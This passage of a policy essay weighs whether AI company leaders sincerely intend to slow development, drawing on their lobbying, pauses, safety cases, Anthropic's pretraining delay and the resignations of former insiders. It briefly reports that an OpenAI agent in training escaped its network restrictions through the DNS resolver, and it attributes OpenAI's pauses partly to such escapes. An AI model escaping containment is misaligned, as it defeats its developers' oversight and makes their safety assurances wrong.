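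Meta put about $65 million into committees that support state politicians friendly to the industry. That fits Zuckerberg's stated view, since he has never claimed to be waiting for rules that bind everyone. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was less than a thousandth of the $30 billion Anthropic raised from investors that month, but it was still a large sum in politics and supported candidates who might regulate the company.

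Amodei also disagreed with most of the industry on federal law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation with no national rules to replace it, and Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. The federal law he outlined in November also would not protect companies from lawsuits or from most stricter state laws, protections that a cartel would normally want.

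I think lobbying is the most informative of the four kinds of evidence, because someone trapped by his competitors, as the leaders say they are, should want the government to restrain every company. Amodei has increasingly acted that way, and Musk did at least once, but OpenAI did not for most of this period. Altman's fear of Google in 2015 may still have been sincere, but OpenAI's lobbying suggests that by 2024 the company was more worried about being restrained at all than about being the only one restrained.

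### What they have done since September 2026

David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government, telling them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He said they should not pretend that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or seek an approval process that would replace product liability. He also doubted that METR was independent, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

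If Sacks meant that the companies should agree with each other, he was recommending the kind of deal for which subscribers sued them six days later. He may instead have meant that each should decide alone, which would be pointless according to the argument about rivals. Sacks wasn't very worried about AI himself. He told CBS that fears of it were "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' responsibility (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He dared the companies in order to expose them, and he would have been content for them to fail.

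The leaders have acted partly as if they believe their reasons. Altman told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). On 14 September, explaining what would change, he wrote that policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had concentrated on the release of finished models and did not cover what happens while a model is still in development. Constantin reports that OpenAI now writes safety cases before large training runs, which are meant to fill that gap.

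Six days after that post, an agent that OpenAI was training and testing escaped through the DNS resolver. OpenAI had begun training its newest model in August, so the new procedure may not have applied to the agent. But the escape shows that a safety case, a written argument that a run is safe, can be wrong, since OpenAI had believed that its network restrictions worked. Safety cases slow development only if the company sometimes finds one unconvincing and doesn't start the run. Outsiders can't judge how often that happens unless OpenAI tells them or lets its evaluators tell them.

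Anthropic took larger steps on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers.

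Moving the researchers may be the most convincing of these measures. A company can announce a delay that it would have needed anyway, but senior researchers are scarce, competitors would gladly hire them, and assigning them to security takes them away from work on the next model. Amodei added that no incident had forced the delay. An insincere leader would have had less reason to order an unforced delay, so it is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pauses.

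The main doubt is whether the pause set Anthropic back much. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if the company was using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably than a whistleblower if they can see the training schedule and are allowed to publish what they find.

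Lifland accepts that the delay is real but doubts it achieves much. In his group's model, putting off pretraining for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on future ones. If the company kept to this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

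Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be correct, since six weeks may matter a great deal to customers choosing between two companies but hardly affect when AI becomes dangerous. In that case, the delay is a fairly costly signal but does little to improve safety.

Anthropic is pacing in Altman's sense, but it is also progressing considerably faster than it was before anyone promised to slow down. If METR's figure is right and Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as a year ago, it could make no progress for six weeks and still cover in one year what used to take about 21 months.

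Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. This is some evidence against the claim that investors would punish a company for a modest delay, though newly listed shares can jump for many reasons and some buyers may have been responding to other parts of the news. Berkowitz had suggested in September that the choice might be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches", and so far investors do not seem to have lost even that much.

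The companies have kept releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned release date of the model it shelved. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced that general releases of new frontier models would wait for better safeguards against misuse. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models. Amodei wants to limit self-improvement, so the announcement supports the view that Hassabis's endorsement did not commit Google to anything.

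Musk's support has been the hardest to connect with any action, since his company has announced nothing on the scale of Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's pauses.

### What former insiders and outside judges make of them

Several insiders have concluded that AI companies put speed ahead of safety when the two conflict. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power. Kokotajlo left the same spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed that this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he had shown more willingness to lose money for his beliefs than most chief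 executives have.

However, Leike then joined Anthropic, which suggests he thought that frontier companies differ in how careful they are. Amodei and his co-founders had made the same judgement about OpenAI when they quit. The argument about worse rivals depends on such a difference, and these people risked their careers on the belief that it exists.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, also resigned, in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause alone. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". This is a milder charge than Leike's because it describes people who have values but find them hard to follow. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought that executives were privately more frightened than they sounded. If he is right, some sceptics are wrong to suspect them of exaggerating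 the danger to advertise their products, but it is also harder to explain why they have slowed down so little.

People who resign over safety are more critical than those who stay, and those who stay have shares and colleagues to consider, so neither group is a fair sample. Those who resigned also learned much more about how the companies treat safety day to day than about what Altman or Amodei would do if every rival stopped.

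Timothy Noah, an outside critic, is more interested in who writes the rules than in what the leaders feel. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), he calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On that view, legislators can regulate Amodei's company without first deciding whether he is sincere. This seems right, but a rival company or the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe him before agreeing to a pause.

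Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. That last point applies to much of the evidence above. The Mythos restriction may have been partly due to a shortage of computing power, and OpenAI's pauses were certainly partly due to the escapes.

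Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, offers the best defence of Amodei's consistency. He argues that Amodei's conduct matches his words. In his reading, Amodei holds that everyone should slow down, including Anthropic, but that Anthropic will not stop alone unless it thinks disaster is otherwise inevitable. Dearnaley supposes that there is about an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and only a 60% chance if somebody else does, and concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet.

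The numbers are his own illustration, and they leave out how much Anthropic's presence speeds up the other companies. If Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of coming first, a gap of 20 points justifies carrying on only if that speeding up adds less than five points to the risk. Dearnaley also remarks that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. If so, Amodei held back when his closest competitor could not take advantage, and a delay while OpenAI was at full speed would be better evidence of how much he is willing to lose.
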